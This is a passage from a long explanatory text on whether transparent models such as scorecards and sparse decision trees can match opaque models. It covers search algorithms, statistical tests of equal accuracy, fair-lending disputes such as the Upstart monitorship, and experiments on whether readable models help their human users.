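Babbar and colleagues found a way to skip much of this work. They noticed that CART's short-sighted method loses the most accuracy near the top of a tree and does almost as well as a full search near the leaves. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the first few questions and fills in the rest quickly. On records of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT took about 10, and an even faster version usually took about one, with very little loss of accuracy.

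Listing all the good trees takes longer than finding one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists them from best to worst, so an analyst can stop it at any time and keep the best ones. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* by accepting an approximate list. At each possible question, PRAXIS quickly builds a fairly good tree from that point on and drops the question if even this tree would score too badly. The table compares its run times with those of TreeFARMS, SORTeD and RESPLIT, a version of SPLIT that lists many trees.

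| Data | Records | Yes-or-no variables | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| FICO credit lines | 2,502 | 65 | did not finish | 52 s | 9 s | 0.4 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 39 minutes | 26 s |

"Did not finish" means that the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. These runs used trees of up to five levels and a high penalty of λ = 0.02 per leaf, so each extra leaf had to raise accuracy by at least two percentage points. A lender would want a lower penalty, which usually makes searches take longer. On a set of news articles at λ = 0.005, PRAXIS still found the best tree in under three minutes, while a program that guarantees the best tree took more than 20 hours.

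AI agents have also begun to invent new kinds of readable models. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex repeatedly proposed models, tested them on 65 data tables and revised them. Some of the resulting models combined accuracy and interpretability better than a wide range of existing methods. But the interpretability score measured how well other AI agents could use a model, and a model that suits an agent may be too long or too strange for a loan officer. The experiment also tested only models that predict quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes such as default. Agents could presumably search for scorecards in the same way if the interpretability score came from tests with people, but those tests would be slower and more expensive.

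For data like FICO's, computing time is no longer a good reason to skip the search for a transparent model. Most of the remaining effort comes from people who understand the records, choose sensible variables and check the results.

### Why the search has to aim at legibility

Most research on how hard an organisation should search concerns discrimination, where the aim is an equally accurate model with less disparity between groups. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US enforcement actions and listed finding such a model among five problems that need more research. Some results from the discrimination research also apply to the search for a transparent model.

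Because so many models are about equally accurate, an organisation might hope to find a better one by chance. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, tested whether this works for reducing disparity. They treated a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions, one for each person, and started from the list with the highest expected accuracy. They then compared two ways of searching within a fixed tolerance for lost accuracy. A deliberate search changed the predictions that reduced disparity most for the least loss of accuracy, while a random search picked any list within the tolerance.

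The deliberate search did much better than random lists. On a German credit data set and a large set of health records, it removed the whole gap in positive predictions between two groups while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, a data set about income, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. With a tolerance of two points on the German data, taking the best of 40 random lists would cut the gap by 46 per cent. On the health data, random lists helped very little. These figures are optimistic for a real lender, because many of the lists do not correspond to any model that ordinary training would produce.

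Chance is an even worse way to find a transparent model. Suppose the lender's scorecard uses 10 out of 23 yes-or-no facts and gives each a whole number of points from −5 to 5. Counting the different cut-offs, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ such scorecards. If 500 of its applicants have a 55 per cent chance of default, as in the earlier example, the lender can reverse its predictions for any combination of them and expect to stay within its tolerance. That gives about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ equally acceptable lists of predictions, and hardly any of them could come from one of these scorecards. So a lender that retrains its opaque model a thousand times and keeps the best version has not searched for a transparent one.

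### Whether the search is too hard

A firm might object that the search is mathematically hopeless. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examined two versions of this objection about searches for less discriminatory models. They found some truth in both, but they call both mathematical limits on the search weak.

The first limit is a conflict between accuracy and equal approval rates. Suppose the lender has 5,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 55 per cent of the first group would repay, compared with 45 per cent of the second. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of ten percentage points. Closing the gap takes at least 500 mistakes, such as refusing 500 people in the first group who would have repaid, so equal approval rates are impossible above 95 per cent accuracy. But the lender's opaque model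 is 73 per cent accurate, so there are other sets of decisions with the same accuracy and no gap. Laufer and colleagues add that such decisions may be hard to reach with any reasonable model.

The other limit is computational. They prove that finding the least discriminatory set of decisions is NP-hard, even for a firm that knows everyone's true chance of each outcome. But they also give an efficient method that gets as close to the best answer as the firm likes. If the law requires firms to adopt an alternative only when it is better by some minimum amount, a firm with this knowledge can ensure that no such alternative remains.

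Neither reassurance applies directly to legibility. In both proofs, the firm can change its decision about one kind of applicant without affecting the others, but a lender that changes the points for missed payments affects everyone who has missed one. No similar theorem guarantees that a one-page scorecard exists at 73 per cent accuracy, or that an efficient method will come close to the best one. The tolerance still helps in the same way, because the lender needs only a scorecard within 50 loans of the opaque model, not the best one possible. Experiments are also encouraging. Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with a program guaranteed to find the best tree, on up to 50 versions of real data sets and at three values of λ. When PRAXIS was set to list near-best trees, the best one it found had exactly the optimal score every time.

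Laufer and colleagues also warn that anyone can beat a firm's model on past data by memorising the answers, so courts should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on new cases. This warning favours transparent models. The problem is serious if a plaintiff uses a huge neural network to challenge a simple model, but much less serious if the plaintiff uses a scorecard to challenge a complicated one, because a ten-line form has little room to memorise 40,000 loans.

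They also searched on real data, training up to 100 similar models and keeping the one with the least disparity on a separate set of records. For random forests on the Adult data, retraining on resampled records reduced disparity by about one percentage point on new data without reducing performance. But the chosen model was truly the best of the 100 only 37 per cent of the time, and on the much smaller German data only about 1 per cent of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be better. A search for legible models has less of this problem, because a scorecard's length is known from the start and doesn't change when new applicants arrive, so only its accuracy is uncertain.

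### What a completed search can prove

To show that an equally accurate transparent model exists, a lender only needs to find one, such as a scorecard, by any method. Showing that none exists is much harder, but a program such as GOSDT can do this for a limited class of models.

Suppose the lender runs GOSDT at λ = 0.001, and the best tree has 8 leaves and a training error of 27.9 per cent. Its score is 0.279 + 0.008 = 0.287. Since no tree in the class scores lower, a tree with k leaves must have a training error of at least 0.287 − 0.001k. A tree therefore needs at least 12 leaves to reach a training error of 27.5 per cent. If the lender's staff can read trees with at most 10 leaves, the lender has proved that no readable tree in the class is that accurate on its training data.

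An unfinished run can still prove that a tree needs at least a certain number of leaves to reach a given training error. GOSDT tracks the lowest score that any remaining tree could have and reports how far the best tree so far is from that limit. If the limit is 0.285 when the lender stops the run, the same calculation shows that a training error of 27.5 per cent requires at least 10 leaves.

Such a proof has four main restrictions:

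- It applies to training data, and a tree that is slightly worse there may be better on new loans. The difference should usually be small for short trees and 40,000 records, but the lender's tolerance is small too.
- It covers only the chosen form. A scorecard that adds up ten small effects can be more accurate than any short tree, because a tree needs many leaves to imitate a sum.
- It covers only the cut-offs that the analyst supplied. Many of these programs first turn a quantity such as income into yes-or-no questions, and if the analyst offers only "above $30,000" and "above $60,000", the proof ignores every tree that splits at $45,000. *ArborEnum* (2026) reports that coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees, and presents the first program that lists all of them exactly while working with the original quantities.
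- It takes the variables as given. Better records might allow a short tree to do what no short tree can do now.

The faster programs give weaker proof that a search has missed nothing. In tests on 22 data sets, PRAXIS found at least 98 per cent of the good trees on average, and often all of them, but it doesn't guarantee that it will find every one. A sensible lender might use PRAXIS to look for a transparent model, and turn to an exact program only if PRAXIS finds none and the lender wants to defend its opaque model.

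### When to stop an unfinished search

No program can try every way of grouping variables or preparing records, so some searches have no natural end. In the debate about discrimination, critics object that a firm could always train one more model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) answers this objection with a stopping rule. The firm trains models one at a time by a partly random procedure and keeps the one with the least disparity. It stops when the expected benefit of training one more is smaller than the cost.

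The firm does not know the expected benefit, but it can calculate an upper limit by multiplying two numbers. The first is a limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far. After t models, for any t above 1, this limit is

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk of error that the firm accepts. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.3 per cent after 101 models and about 1 per cent after 1,001. The other number is the largest possible improvement, which is simply the remaining disparity, since disparity can't fall below zero.

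If the best model so far has a disparity of ten percentage points, the expected reduction from training one more is at most 0.73 of a point after 101 models and 0.1 of a point after 1,001. Suppose each model costs $10 to train and the firm values each point of reduction at $100. Another model is then worth training only if the expected reduction is at least 0.1 of a point, so the firm may stop by the 1,001st. It can check the limit on the expected reduction after every model without losing the 95 per cent confidence.

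The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The firm must fix its training procedure in advance, each model must be an independent draw from it, and only models accurate enough to use count. The winning model usually looks better on test data than it really is, because its score is partly good luck, and Hays and colleagues assume that this exaggeration does not shrink as the search goes on. Stronger assumptions give a tighter limit. For example, the limit falls by half if better models are always at least as rare as worse ones.

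Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about four million models in all. The true gain from training one more model fell to hundredths of a percentage point within about 60 models in every case, and within fewer than 10 in several. The rule had no access to the true gain, and it typically continued for tens of models too long, or more for mortgages and for logistic regression. The extra models cost only about $0.00004 each. But each training set came from a sample of only 3,000 records, and they warn that lenders with millions of records may see different gains and much higher costs.

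They suggest that the same method could certify other searches, such as a search for the most accurate model. A lender could use it to search for a transparent model by generating scorecards with randomly chosen variables and settings. Suppose the lender has tried 1,001 scorecards and none comes within its tolerance of the opaque model's accuracy. A scorecard within the tolerance would have to be more accurate than all of them, so, if the lender can measure accuracy precisely, the chance that the next one succeeds is at most about 1 per cent.

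That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance is 1 per cent, another 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At the prices in the experiments, those 100 attempts would cost less than a cent. When scorecards are this cheap to fit, a thousand failures do not justify giving up. The lender would do better to run an optimiser than to keep drawing at random. The rule is more useful where each attempt is expensive, for example because a specialist has to prepare the data again.

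The rule also doesn't suit the way people improve readable models. In the fourth and fifth steps of the search, the lender reads a scorecard, notices a mistake and uses what it learned to choose the next scorecard. The attempts are then no longer independent draws from a fixed procedure, a case that Hays and colleagues leave to future work. A lender that works this way has to rely on a record of what it tried, including the forms, variables, values of λ and programs.

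A regulator can also use the stopping rule in reverse. Hays and colleagues show that when a firm stopped searching, together with the cost of each model, puts an upper limit on how much the firm can have valued further improvement. A lender that gave up after 20 scorecards costing a fraction of a cent each would find it hard to argue that the search had become too expensive.

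## How to tell whether two models are equally accurate

In the lender's first test, the scorecard was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model, within the half-point tolerance. Other test loans would have given a different gap, and the lender may have looked at these loans while choosing among scorecards. Suppose it tests the two finished models again, on 10,000 past applicants whose records it has not used before. The opaque model predicts 7,260 outcomes correctly (72.6 per cent) and the scorecard 7,230 (72.3 per cent).

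The new gap of 0.3 points is also within the tolerance. But the lender cares about future applicants, and the gap for them could be larger or smaller than the one it measured. The table shows how the two models' results overlap.

| | Scorecard right | Scorecard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model right | 6,795 | 465 |
| Opaque model wrong | 435 | 2,305 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 9,100 applicants, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the other 900. If the models were equally accurate, each of those 900 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 465 to 435 would occur by chance about one time in three.

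Let b be the number of people only the opaque model gets right, c the number only the scorecard gets right, and n the number tested. When the gap is small, a 95 per cent confidence interval for it is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c)/n

This gives 0.3 ± 0.6 points, or about −0.3 to +0.9, so the scorecard could be slightly better or almost a full point worse. Statisticians call the interval *paired* because both models predict for the same people. If the lender had tested each model on a separate group of 10,000, the interval would have run from about −0.9 to +1.5, because one group might have been harder to predict than the other.

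### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

The interval includes zero, so the lender's data show no statistically significant difference between the models. A test that is too small can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't establish that the models are equally accurate, though people often take it as evidence that they are.

Suppose the lender had tested only 400 applicants, with 23 classified correctly by the opaque model alone and 13 by the scorecard alone. The opaque model would be 2.5 points more accurate, with an interval from about −0.4 to +5.4 points. This difference is not significant either, yet the scorecard could be five points worse. If "no significant difference" were enough to establish equality, anyone who wanted two models to count as equal could run a small test.

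A very large test causes the opposite problem. With a million applicants and the same rate of disagreement, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would be clearly statistically significant, although few people would care about one extra error in a thousand.

A non-inferiority test avoids both problems. Medical researchers use it to check whether a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as the standard one, and they call the largest shortfall they will accept the *margin*. For the lender, the test has three steps.

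1. Before the test, fix the margin.
2. Test both models on the same new applicants and calculate the paired interval for the gap.
3. Accept the scorecard as equally accurate only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

The lender's interval ends at about 0.9 points, so the scorecard passes if the margin is one point and fails if it is half a point. A scorecard that was actually one point worse would pass the one-point test only about 2.5 per cent of the time. A small test produces a wide interval, and the scorecard is likely to fail, so anyone who wants to show that the models are equally accurate has a reason to collect more data.

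The lender has to set the margin before seeing the interval, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that produces the verdict they want. A manager who prefers the opaque model could choose 0.8 points, and one who prefers the scorecard could choose 1.0.

Failing the half-point test does not show that the opaque model is better. The data are consistent with a gap of 0.9 points and also with no gap, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The applicant loses if she must show that the scorecard is within half a point, and the lender loses if it must show that its opaque model is more accurate. More data could resolve the uncertainty, but if the true gap is 0.3 points, the lender would need about 86,000 test applicants for an even chance of passing at half a point. A lender without the burden of proof could also keep the test small, which would leave the result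 inconclusive.

### What a small gap costs

A margin should reflect what the extra errors cost. If the scorecard's accuracy is 0.3 percentage points lower, it makes 30 more errors per 10,000 applicants. If refusing a good borrower loses the lender $1,000 in profit and lending to someone who defaults loses it $5,000, those errors cost between $30,000 ($3 per applicant) if all are refusals of good borrowers and $150,000 ($15 per applicant) if all are loans to people who default. The lender can compare that cost with what it would save by using a model its staff can check. This comparison leaves out the harm to people the lender wrongly refuses, which is one reason not to let the lender set the margin alone.

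The same margin can have very different consequences in medicine. In the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues, the readable system was 0.4 points less accurate on its clearest cases, which comes to 68 more wrong predictions across about 17,000 kidneys. Not every wrong prediction deprives someone of a transplant, but a hospital would have good reason to choose a smaller margin than a bank would.

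Small losses can also add up. If a lender replaces its model every year and accepts each new one that is up to half a point less accurate than the last, it could lose five points in a decade without any model failing the test. It can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the most accurate model it knows of, even if it has retired that model.

### The thresholds lenders use

US lenders already face this question when they look for models that reduce disparities between groups, because they must decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the practice. Some described searching thousands of candidate models for the fairest one within 1 to 2 per cent of the best performance. A former regulator knew of several companies that accepted no loss. One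 vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

Firms nearly always settled the threshold case by case, and the business side usually had the final say. Several interviewees wanted regulators to publish a number. Two vendors pointed out that a firm might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, yet reject a fairer model for a much smaller loss. This inconsistency is a good reply to a firm that calls every small loss intolerable, but it doesn't make 5 per cent the right margin. Retraining is expensive, so a firm may tolerate a temporary loss that it would not accept in a new model.

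The most detailed public dispute about a threshold concerns Upstart, a US lending platform that uses an opaque model. The law firm Relman Colfax began monitoring the model in December 2020 under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides never agreed on how to judge whether an alternative model performs as well.

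The monitor based its rule on the uncertainty in the existing model's score. According to Relman Colfax's third report, from 2022, Upstart tested the model on five portions of its data and averaged the results. From the spread among those results, the monitor estimated a 68 per cent chance that the average error on similar new data would fall within 10 points of the reported average, on Upstart's confidential error scale. The monitor would accept a less discriminatory model whose average error fell within that range, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted the range when it deployed its own model. Upstart instead wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

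Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some portions of the data are harder for every model, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation, while the monitor's range includes it. The monitor's range also widens as the test shrinks, so less accurate models can qualify as equally accurate when the test is small. Accepting uncertainty in a score of around 72.6 per cent also doesn't commit a lender to accepting a model that averages 72.2.

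The monitor was right about the practical problem, however. If the data set is large enough, a paired comparison with no margin will eventually reject any alternative that is even slightly worse. Relman Colfax warns that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, even when the loss has little or no effect on its business. A non-inferiority test measures the gap the way Upstart did, but also checks whether the gap is large enough to matter, which was the monitor's concern.

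The lender's scorecard passes some of these rules and fails others:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No measured loss | 72.3 is below 72.6 | Fails |
| No significant difference | The interval, −0.3 to +0.9, includes zero | Passes |
| Inside the opaque model's 68 per cent range | The range is about 72.2 to 73.0 | Passes |
| Non-inferior, half-point margin | 0.9 is above 0.5 | Fails |
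| Non-inferior, one-point margin | 0.9 is below 1.0 | Passes |

### Which errors the measure counts

Two models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error. Suppose the opaque model makes 2,740 errors, refusing 1,370 good borrowers and lending to 1,370 people who default, while the scorecard makes 2,770 errors, refusing 1,170 good borrowers and lending to 1,600 people who default. If each refusal costs the lender $1,000 and each bad loan costs $5,000, the opaque model's errors cost $8.22 million and the scorecard's $9.17 million, a difference of $95 per applicant. The lender might be able to remove most of this difference by raising the scorecard's cut-off, so it should compare the models at the cut-offs it would use.

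Black, Bogen and colleagues found that some fair-lending teams measured performance by accuracy, some by AUC and some by forecast losses in dollars. Others used KS, which measures how far a model separates the scores of people who default from those of people who repay. Two models can be equal on one of these measures and differ on another. In Relman Colfax's tests, an alternative called Model 2 was 4.8 points worse than Upstart's model on Upstart's error scale, which covers both default and early repayment. For default alone, the two were practically indistinguishable.

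The monitor also estimated that Model 2 would increase the number of accepted loans by 3.7 per cent, raising Upstart's fee income, but would reduce the expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans by 3.6 per cent. These estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which the monitor knew was false. They still show that a "small" gap between models can benefit one company while reducing another's profit.

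Accuracy at a single cut-off is also weak evidence that a model's probabilities are right. A model is *calibrated* if, among people to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent default. Calibration matters most to a lender that sets interest rates by risk, because it will overcharge a borrower whose risk the model overstates. The lender can easily correct a scorecard's overall calibration by looking up how often past borrowers with each point total defaulted and printing those rates on the form.

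### Accuracy for particular groups

A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for particular groups. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. The platform's model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. As a result, loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less than loans to others. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but US law generally forbids lenders from using either in a credit model.

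Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of applicants. If 1,000 of the 10,000 test applicants have short credit histories, the scorecard could be three points less accurate for them and as accurate as the opaque model for everyone else, and the overall gap would still be only 0.3 points. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) criticises fair-lending practice for concentrating on approval rates and interest rates and overlooking other disparities. Differential validity means that a model predicts less accurately for one group than for another. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative model that helped one protected group but predicted meaningfully less accurately for another.

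Checking each group takes a lot of data. If the models disagree about 9 per cent of the 1,000 applicants with short histories, the interval for that group extends about 1.9 points either side of the measured gap. The scorecard would then fail a one-point test for this group even if the measured gap were zero. The lender can include more people from small groups in its test, or accept a wider margin for them and say so. The scorecard may also prove more accurate for applicants with short histories, since a complex model trained mostly on long credit histories can do badly on short ones.

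### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Laufer and colleagues call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the known outcome of a case. All 10,000 applicants in the lender's test received loans, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the models are for the kind of applicant the lender has always refused.

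If the opaque model made the past decisions, the test data leaves out everyone it refused, which biases the comparison. A good borrower whom it wrongly refused counts neither as an error for the opaque model nor as a success for a scorecard that would have approved her. But the test does include good borrowers whom the opaque model approved and the scorecard would have refused, and each of those counts against the scorecard. The omissions can also help the scorecard, by hiding bad borrowers whom the opaque model rightly refused and the scorecard would have approved. The lender cannot tell from its own records which effect is larger.

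Upstart's data had this gap too. Relman Colfax notes that the data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted, and that it is very difficult to simulate how refused applicants would have performed.

The lender has two partial remedies. It could buy credit records that show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although those who got no loan anywhere would still be missing. Or it could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approved 500 and half defaulted at a loss of $5,000 each, the test would cost about $1.25 million, minus whatever the other 250 loans earned. A large bank might be able to afford this, but a small one probably couldn't. A hospital or a court cannot always use the same method, because withholding treatment or releasing prisoners at random could do serious harm.

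### Test data used more than once

If the lender tests many scorecards on the same loans and keeps the best, it selects partly for luck. Suppose it tries 200 scorecards, each truly one point less accurate than the opaque model, and measurements are typically off by 0.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best scorecard will appear to be only about 0.2 points behind. Real scorecards resemble one another, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still bring the best one within a half-point tolerance. The opaque model's measured accuracy is inflated in the same way if its developers tried hundreds of versions.

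The usual solution is to set aside records that nobody uses until both models are finished, and then to test both models on them once. The organisation can give those records to an outsider, who runs the test and reports the result.

In a lawsuit, there may be no records left that neither side has seen. Laufer and colleagues point out that both sides have by then seen the data on which the firm built its model, and that outcomes for newer applicants can take years to arrive. They therefore want courts to ask how an alternative is likely to perform on new cases, a criterion that favours a short scorecard.

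### Changed conditions

Even a fair test on records that weren't used to build the models measures their accuracy on past cases. Upstart's loans ran for three or five years, so a lender that waits for such loans to finish is testing its models on people who applied in a different economy. If a complex model is more accurate because it relies on details that later change, it may lose that advantage.

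Relman Colfax found an example of this when it trained a model on Upstart loans made before December 2018, along with an alternative designed to reduce disparities. On other loans from the same years, the alternative was 8.9 points worse on the error scale. On loans made in early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five portions. Some caution is warranted because Relman Colfax chose which variables to drop using records that included the 2019 loans. The alternative was also a complex model, so this does not show that simple models last longer.

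In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) makes the stronger case that simple models hold up better where conditions change. Lukas trained three models on 75,088 loans from the platform LendingClub and tested them on 668,651 loans from later in the period 2011 to 2016. The AUC of a neural network fell by 0.039 from its training score of 0.720, that of boosted trees fell by 0.020, and that of a logistic regression with eight variables rose by 0.020.

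A flexible model usually scores lower on new records than on its training data, even if nothing in the world has changed. Lukas also ranks the models by how little their scores change, but a lender cares more about which score ends up higher.

The difference matters in Lukas's other main test, which predicts deaths in intensive care from 68,546 stays between 2008 and 2019. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 in the last period. A logistic regression with variables chosen by experts stayed almost level, at 0.733 in the first period and 0.739 in the last. The neural network still ranked patients better in the last period, although Lukas counts the result as a win for the simple model. The neural network's worst score, 0.740, was also higher than the regression's, 0.716.

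These results justify discounting a complex model's lead on old data, but they are weak evidence that a simple model will overtake it. A lender can check whether it does by running both models on new applicants, using only one to make decisions, and repeating the non-inferiority test as outcomes arrive. Lukas estimates that a credit model loses half of its advantage over a basic rule in one to three years, so the lender should not treat a single test as final.

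### The accuracy of the model and of its user

All these tests compare models, but in many settings a person makes the final decision. Suppose loan officers overrule 500 of the opaque model's 10,000 predictions and are right half the time. Accuracy stays at 72.6 per cent. Now suppose they overrule 500 of the scorecard's predictions and are right in 275 cases, because they can see which facts the form left out. Accuracy rises from 72.3 to 72.8 per cent, so the less accurate model leads to more accurate decisions.

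The opposite could happen if officers who can read the scorecard become too confident in their own judgment and overrule the scorecard when it is right. Only an experiment with real users can establish which effect is larger. Where a lender's software decides on its own, nobody overrules the model, so the decisions are as accurate as the model is.

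## What a transparent model gives its users and the people it judges

The lender could use either model if nobody gained from being able to read the scorecard, because the opaque model would then burden nobody. Advocates of readable models say that they let staff catch wrong entries, experts find flaws in the data, and users allow for facts that the model leaves out. They also say that the people the model judges can contest a decision, or work out how to get a different one next time. Some of these benefits are easy to demonstrate, but experiments have cast doubt on others.

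### Errors on the form

Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS's 130 or more inputs seem to be common and have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. Suppose that whoever fills in the form gets 1 per cent of the entries wrong, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of at least one error on a form with n items is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each item of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 73 per cent for a model that uses 130 items. It is about 10 per cent for a ten-line scorecard and 3 per cent for the short CORELS model, which uses only age, sex and number of prior crimes. Rudin calls such errors a kind of procedural unfairness, because two identical people can get different decisions by chance.

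Many of these errors are harmless, since one wrong answer out of 130 may hardly change the score. On a three-item form, a wrong number of prior crimes can easily reverse the prediction. But the long form contains about 43 times as many errors on average, so the short form causes fewer wrong predictions unless each of its errors is more than 43 times as likely to change the prediction.

This benefit comes from the model being short, so a secret formula with three inputs would have it too. If people can also read the model, they have a chance to catch the errors that remain. An applicant can compare ten lines with her own records and see at once whether a wrong entry led to her loan being denied. A lender with an opaque model can also rerun it with a corrected entry, but someone has to find the error first, and nobody can tell by looking at the model which of its hundreds of inputs to check.

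### Flaws in the data

*Intelligible Models for Health Care* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a readable model exposing a flaw. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records included a rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of death.

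In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away from people who needed it. The researchers worried that the neural network had learned the pattern, along with others they could not see, so they chose a simpler model. Caruana and colleagues later built an additive model in which asthma again appeared protective, but doctors could see that term and remove it.

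No test of accuracy on past records would have revealed the problem, because patients with asthma died less often in the test data too. A model that predicted a lower risk for them would score higher than one that didn't. A transparent model and an opaque one can therefore be equally accurate by a strict test and both be dangerous, but only the transparent one lets doctors find the danger by reading it.

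The hospital could have benefited from a readable model without deploying it. It could have used one to check the records, corrected any problems it found, and then trained an opaque model on the corrected data. This would have dealt with the asthma problem, but equally accurate models often rely on different variables, so the opaque model might contain a flaw that the readable one does not.

Rudin's work on New York's manholes is another example, because engineers found errors in the data by reading the models. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) also argue that experts can compare a readable model with what they know about a disease, though they do not measure how often this exposes a mistake. It is hard to estimate how common the benefit is, because people write about the flaws they found and not those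 they missed.

### Facts the model leaves out

COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account. Judges are supposed to combine it with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. A judge with a readable formula could see that the charge's seriousness is missing.

A loan officer has a similar problem when an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. If the scorecard has no line for income or employment, the officer knows the job is new information. If it has a line for income, the officer can work out how many points the new salary would earn. An opaque model makes this difficult even if the lender publishes the model's inputs, because the score may already reflect part of the same information through, say, the applicant's spending.

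Researchers have directly tested whether being able to read a model helps people notice when to overrule it, and the results are discouraging.

### Experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction. Some had a model that used two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the formula.

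Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone who read the formula could in principle work out why. The researchers measured how far participants moved away from the inflated price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | People corrected it less |
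| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a sentence pointed out the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, which suggests that a visible formula can be too long to help.

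Transparency also did not make people more likely to follow the model when it was right. On ordinary apartments, participants strayed from the transparent two-fact model about as much as from the opaque eight-fact one. They would have done better on average by copying the prediction.

The participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar formula for a few minutes, whereas a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may learn its weaknesses. Still, these experiments are a good reason not to assume that people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. If a lender wants its officers to catch the scorecard's mistakes, it should probably ask for their own judgment first and flag unusual applications, rather than just show them the points.

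The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model. They knew which apartments it would get wrong because they could see how much it added for each bathroom, and they say that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The pneumonia researchers were in a similar position. People who have time to study a model for faults may benefit from being able to read it, even when people who use it on one case after another do not.

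### Experiments with other users

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people employed in education and 168 in real estate. The education group used models that predicted which students would fail, and the real-estate group used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one opaque model, with or without a post-hoc explanation. Participants had to predict the model's output for a new case and name the fact that most influenced that output.

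On average, people did no better with the readable models and rated them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the question at the top was the most important, even when it was not. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

The comparison was less one-sided than that conclusion suggests, because everyone, including users of the opaque model, received an overview showing the overall importance of each fact. Some participants also misunderstood the second task and named the fact that mattered most for the case in front of them. And the study measured understanding rather than the quality of decisions. But it shows that a model of a type computer scientists call interpretable can be no clearer to its users than an opaque one. A lender that claims the benefits of legibility should test whether loan officers and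 applicants understand its scorecard.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to rely on a model they can read. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals and earned a bonus for accuracy. All had access to the same additive model, but only about half saw its curves. Some could either use its predictions unchanged or not use them, some could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change the predictions freely.

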